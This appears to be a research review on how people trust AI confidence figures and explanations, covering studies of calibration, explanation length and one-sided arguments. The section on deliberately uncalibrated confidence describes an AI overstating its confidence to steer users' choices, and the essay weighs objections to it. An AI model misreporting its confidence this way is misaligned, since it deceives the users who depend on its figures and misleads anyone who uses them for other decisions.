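People can distrust an AI's confidence and still use its answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced players in a trivia tournament, in teams that included AI systems. In one part of the game, an AI could interrupt a question as soon as it was confident enough to answer. One AI interrupted after a few clues with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ. Its team immediately asked to mute it. Muting stopped the AI from answering by itself,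 but the team would still see its suggestions in the other part of the game, where players discussed each answer before giving it. By contrast, Li and colleagues' participants could only accept or reject each piece of advice.

### Calibrated confidence and feature attributions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared confidence figures with explanations on the same task. They gave 72 people eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer and then chose between it and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, which the researchers had checked against outcomes and found well calibrated. The researchers measured trust by how often people switched to the model's answer, because earlier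 studies suggested that people's stated trust may not match their behavior.

People who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often when the confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see it switched about equally often at every level. Showing calibrated confidence therefore helped people rely on the model more when it was more reliable.

However, their final answers were no more accurate. The task had only two possible answers, so whenever a person and the model disagreed, one of them was right. The model was more accurate than the participants at every level of its confidence, so it was right in most of their disagreements, even when its confidence was low. Someone with no other information would have done best by always taking the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust may improve decisions when people have information that the model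 lacks.

In a second experiment, participants saw a bar for each fact's Shapley value instead of the confidence. When the positive and negative bars nearly cancel out, the prediction is uncertain, so an attentive participant could have inferred the confidence from the bars. Participants apparently did not, because they switched about as often at every level of confidence, as did people who saw neither the bars nor the confidence.

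Only nine people took part in this second experiment, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from explanations. It also measured only reliance on predictions, not whether people believed the explanations. But the model's original predictions were well calibrated, so miscalibration cannot be the reason the explanations failed to help.

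### Longer explanations and more confident wording

Most users of language models see no confidence figure and have to judge an answer from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) studied how well people do this. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

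The models' own token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.6 for the participants' estimates, which was not much better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so people who judged by their everyday experience with chatbots would have tended to be too optimistic.

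The researchers then varied the explanations. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's estimates rose with more confident wording and with longer explanations. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

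In these tests, the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to agree with the model's token probabilities, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

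This was a simulation, because no group saw only matched wording. People who used such a system for weeks might learn to rely on its wording more, or stop noticing it. When told to sound unsure, the model also added reasons for doubt, such as a need for further research, and these may have influenced readers as much as the words "not sure". On the multiple-choice questions, matched wording did not improve people's own answers. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when they suspected the model was wrong.

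A small medical study found that longer explanations had a similar effect. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, asked six radiologists to assess 36 lung nodules with a model's help. The model gave a prediction alone, a prediction with scores for features such as roundness, or a prediction with both scores and example images. When the model was wrong, the radiologists' confidence in its prediction tended to rise as the model gave more explanation. With the fullest explanations, they did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. Six people are too few to establish this, and the researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong half the time, far more often than in its ordinary tests.

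### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who could not easily check the answers. High-school graduates judged whether a model had correctly answered eight questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were right. One group of about 25 people saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

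| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

The researchers conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning increase false trust, but on their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. They suggest that those participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of wrong answers accepted supports their conclusion only slightly. Only one-sided explanations had a higher share than no explanation, and the difference was 4 points. Each percentage in that column comes from about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is about 10 points. Showing people the case for and against an answer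 had the best results, but the study is too small to be confident that it would do so again.

The pattern is more convincing for acceptance overall. People accepted 66% of all answers when they read a case for them and 57% when they read nothing. Kim and colleagues reported a similar effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies in the explanation.

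Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided cases and 57% of the full reasoning. But a different model wrote the one-sided cases after the first model had answered, so those cases could not have been a record of how the first model did it. People's sense that an explanation helped them understand is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful.

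### Explanations that did better than probabilities

Explanations can also improve decisions considerably. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Each group of 20 students saw the model's answers in a different form.

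| Shown with the answer | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were the only group more accurate than ChatGPT-5 itself. They were 25.5 points more accurate than the students who saw probabilities. About 20 of those points came from accepting more of the correct answers, and about 5 from correcting more of the errors.

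This is strong evidence that explanations can help with verbal reasoning, where a reader can check each step against the question. The study did not test calibrated confidence, because ChatGPT-5 stated the probabilities when asked and nobody recalibrated them. They were often very high for wrong answers, and such probabilities do little to help a reader find the errors. But they do not seem to have made students trust the AI too much, since students who saw them rejected 45% of its correct answers.

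The prompt for the explanations may also have mattered. ChatGPT-5 was instructed to comment briefly on each of the four options, so students may have read about the alternatives as well as the chosen answer, much like the arguments for and against an answer that Palod and colleagues tested. But the expert explanations also covered every option, and they helped much less.

Explanations did not help with visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues asked 100 students, in five groups of 20, to find the missing panel in a pattern. All four groups with AI help were much more accurate than the group without it, but no explanation or probability display was significantly better than the answer alone. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors and those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate test, 27 students saw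 the AI's answer first and then an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence in their own answers from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

The two tasks also used different models and different kinds of probability, so the contrast between them may not be due to the difference between words and pictures.

### When people and AI systems disagree

Confidence is most useful when a person and an AI disagree and someone has to choose between their answers. In the trivia tournament, teams agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence figures and explanations of two AI systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. But Gor and colleagues found that when people and AI systems disagreed, choosing an answer by reported confidence was about as accurate as guessing.

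For example, one question was which element is halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The 16 systems came from different developers and calculated confidence in different ways, so 93% from one did not necessarily mean more than 87% from another. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the confidence of different models on a common scale.

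The teams seem to have realised this. By the researchers' count, teams used confidence figures to decide in only 2% of the cases in which they revised their answers, and those decisions were right about half the time. They relied far more on whether the two AI systems agreed. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer while the other was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

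The tournament also provides some evidence about which explanations people believe. Teams tended to choose answers whose explanations quoted the question or resembled it in wording. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently, as judged by a language model, was a better sign that the answer was correct. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both what teams chose and which answers were correct. Gor and colleagues did not control what the explanations contained, so other differences between the systems may account for the pattern.

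### The case for deliberately uncalibrated confidence

Vodrahalli and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model can help people more by reporting uncalibrated confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the 2022 approach as using feedback from people to adjust the reported confidence.

People may not respond to probabilities as they should. Suppose a user is right on 65% of some type of question and an AI is right on 80%, but the user accepts the AI's advice only when it reports at least 90% confidence. If the AI reports a calibrated 80%, the user ignores the advice and is right 65% of the time. If it overstates its confidence as 90%, the user follows the advice and is right 80% of the time.

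Raising an AI's stated confidence improves users' decisions only if the AI is clearly better than the user and the user keeps responding to stated confidence in the same way. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI was only slightly better than the participants, and raising its confidence by 10 points reduced their gain in accuracy. Users who see the outcomes may also learn that predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, and start to discount every figure. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that Vodrahalli's team did not study such effects over time, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

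Adjusting confidence to improve decisions also raises an ethical objection, because a company allowed to do this could also adjust confidence to sell more of a product, and users couldn't tell the difference. Li and colleagues ask whether rules should forbid all such adjustments or allow those made with good intentions. An inflated figure is also wrong for every other purpose. If a hospital uses the same figure to decide which scans to check, more errors will go unchecked.

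Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez make a different argument, that an AI's confidence should fit the user's own. An invented example shows why ordinary calibration may not be enough. A model makes predictions with a confidence of 0.6 for 100 patients and 0.8 for another 100. It is right for 60 patients in the first group and 80 in the second, so it is calibrated. The doctor is sure of her own judgement for half the patients in each group.

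| Model's confidence | Correct when the doctor is unsure | Correct when the doctor is sure | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| 0.8 | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 80 of 100 |

When the doctor is unsure and most needs help, the model is right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.6 but only 70% of the time at 0.8. If she trusts the higher figure more, she relies more on the predictions that are less often right. The solution is to calibrate the model separately for cases where she is sure and cases where she is unsure, which is a form of multicalibration. Where she is unsure, the model would then report 0.8 instead of 0.6, and 0.7 instead of 0.8. The system would have to ask for her own confidence first, and would need enough past cases from her or from similar doctors. Unlike inflated confidence, this makes the figures more accurate for her.

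### Ways of showing confidence

Researchers have shown confidence to users in several forms. Li and colleagues used a percentage with a pointer on a coloured bar. Zhang and colleagues used a sentence stating how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, because earlier research found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. This form also reminds users that the figure describes a group of cases. Steyvers and colleagues used phrases such as "somewhat sure", which fit naturally into a chatbot's answer but are less precise. Cohen and colleagues showed a probability for every option, which lets users see when the second choice was close. None of these studies compared the forms directly, so they do not show which is best.

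Software can also use the AI's confidence directly instead of leaving that to the user. Cohen and colleagues applied a rule to the answers of the 20 students who had seen probabilities for the visual puzzles. If the AI's two most likely options were more than 10 percentage points apart, the rule used the AI's answer, and otherwise it kept the student's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Even without recalibration, then, the probabilities contained useful information that the students had not fully used. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers and have yet to test the rule on new people.

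When a developer knows that a system is overconfident but cannot recalibrate it, Li and colleagues prefer telling users about the miscalibration to hiding the confidence, which would also remove a useful signal of uncertainty. They would also make clear that the miscalibration does not make the predictions less accurate. A display could add the observed accuracy, for example "The system reports 90% confidence. Answers with this figure have been right 80% of the time." Their second experiment gave only a general warning, so it does not show whether people would make better use of this more specific information.

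### Whether miscalibration changes trust in explanations

The experiments provide evidence that miscalibrated confidence changes how people rely on predictions, and that the length and content of an explanation change how much people believe the prediction. They do not establish that miscalibration changes how much people trust the explanation. The next table shows what each study varied and measured.

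| Study | What varied | Trust in confidence | Trust in predictions | Trust in explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average confidence | Ratings | Ratings and reliance | No explanations shown |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Errors in confidence | Bets | Judgements of right or wrong | No explanations shown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Confidence or feature attributions | Not measured | Reliance | Not measured |
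| Steyvers and colleagues | Wording and length | No figures shown | Estimated probabilities | Not measured |
| Gallée and colleagues | Amount of explanation | No figures shown | Ratings and diagnoses | Ratings of helpfulness |
| Palod and colleagues | Type of explanation | No figures shown | Judgements of right or wrong | Ratings of helpfulness |
| Cohen and colleagues | Explanation or probabilities | Ratings of the display | Reliance | Ratings of the explanation |
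| Gor and colleagues | Nothing, as they only observed | Muting | Reliance | Choice between explanations |

None of these studies varied calibration while measuring trust in explanations. Steyvers and colleagues came closest by making the model sound sure or unsure regardless of its real confidence, but they asked people only about the answer. Fluency and length are other possible causes of trust. In the same study, longer text made people more confident even when the wording expressed the same degree of certainty, so an explanation can raise trust even when the confidence figure is accurate.

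A high confidence figure could plausibly have an indirect effect, making the reasons given for an answer seem more convincing by persuading someone that the answer is right. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted 87% of answers when they considered the model's reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not. This is consistent with such an effect, but helpful reasoning could equally have made the answers more believable, or both judgments could have depended on how familiar the question looked.

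An experiment could test whether miscalibrated confidence changes how much people trust a model's explanations. All participants would see the same answers and explanations, but with randomly assigned confidence figures that are too low, accurate or too high. They would rate how much they trust the confidence figure, the answer and the explanation separately, then predict how the model's answer would change if a fact mentioned in the explanation were changed. If high figures raised ratings of the explanation but didn't make these predictions more accurate, miscalibration would have increased trust in the explanation without improving people's understanding of the model. Varying the length of the explanations as well would show whether length or the confidence figure affects trust more.
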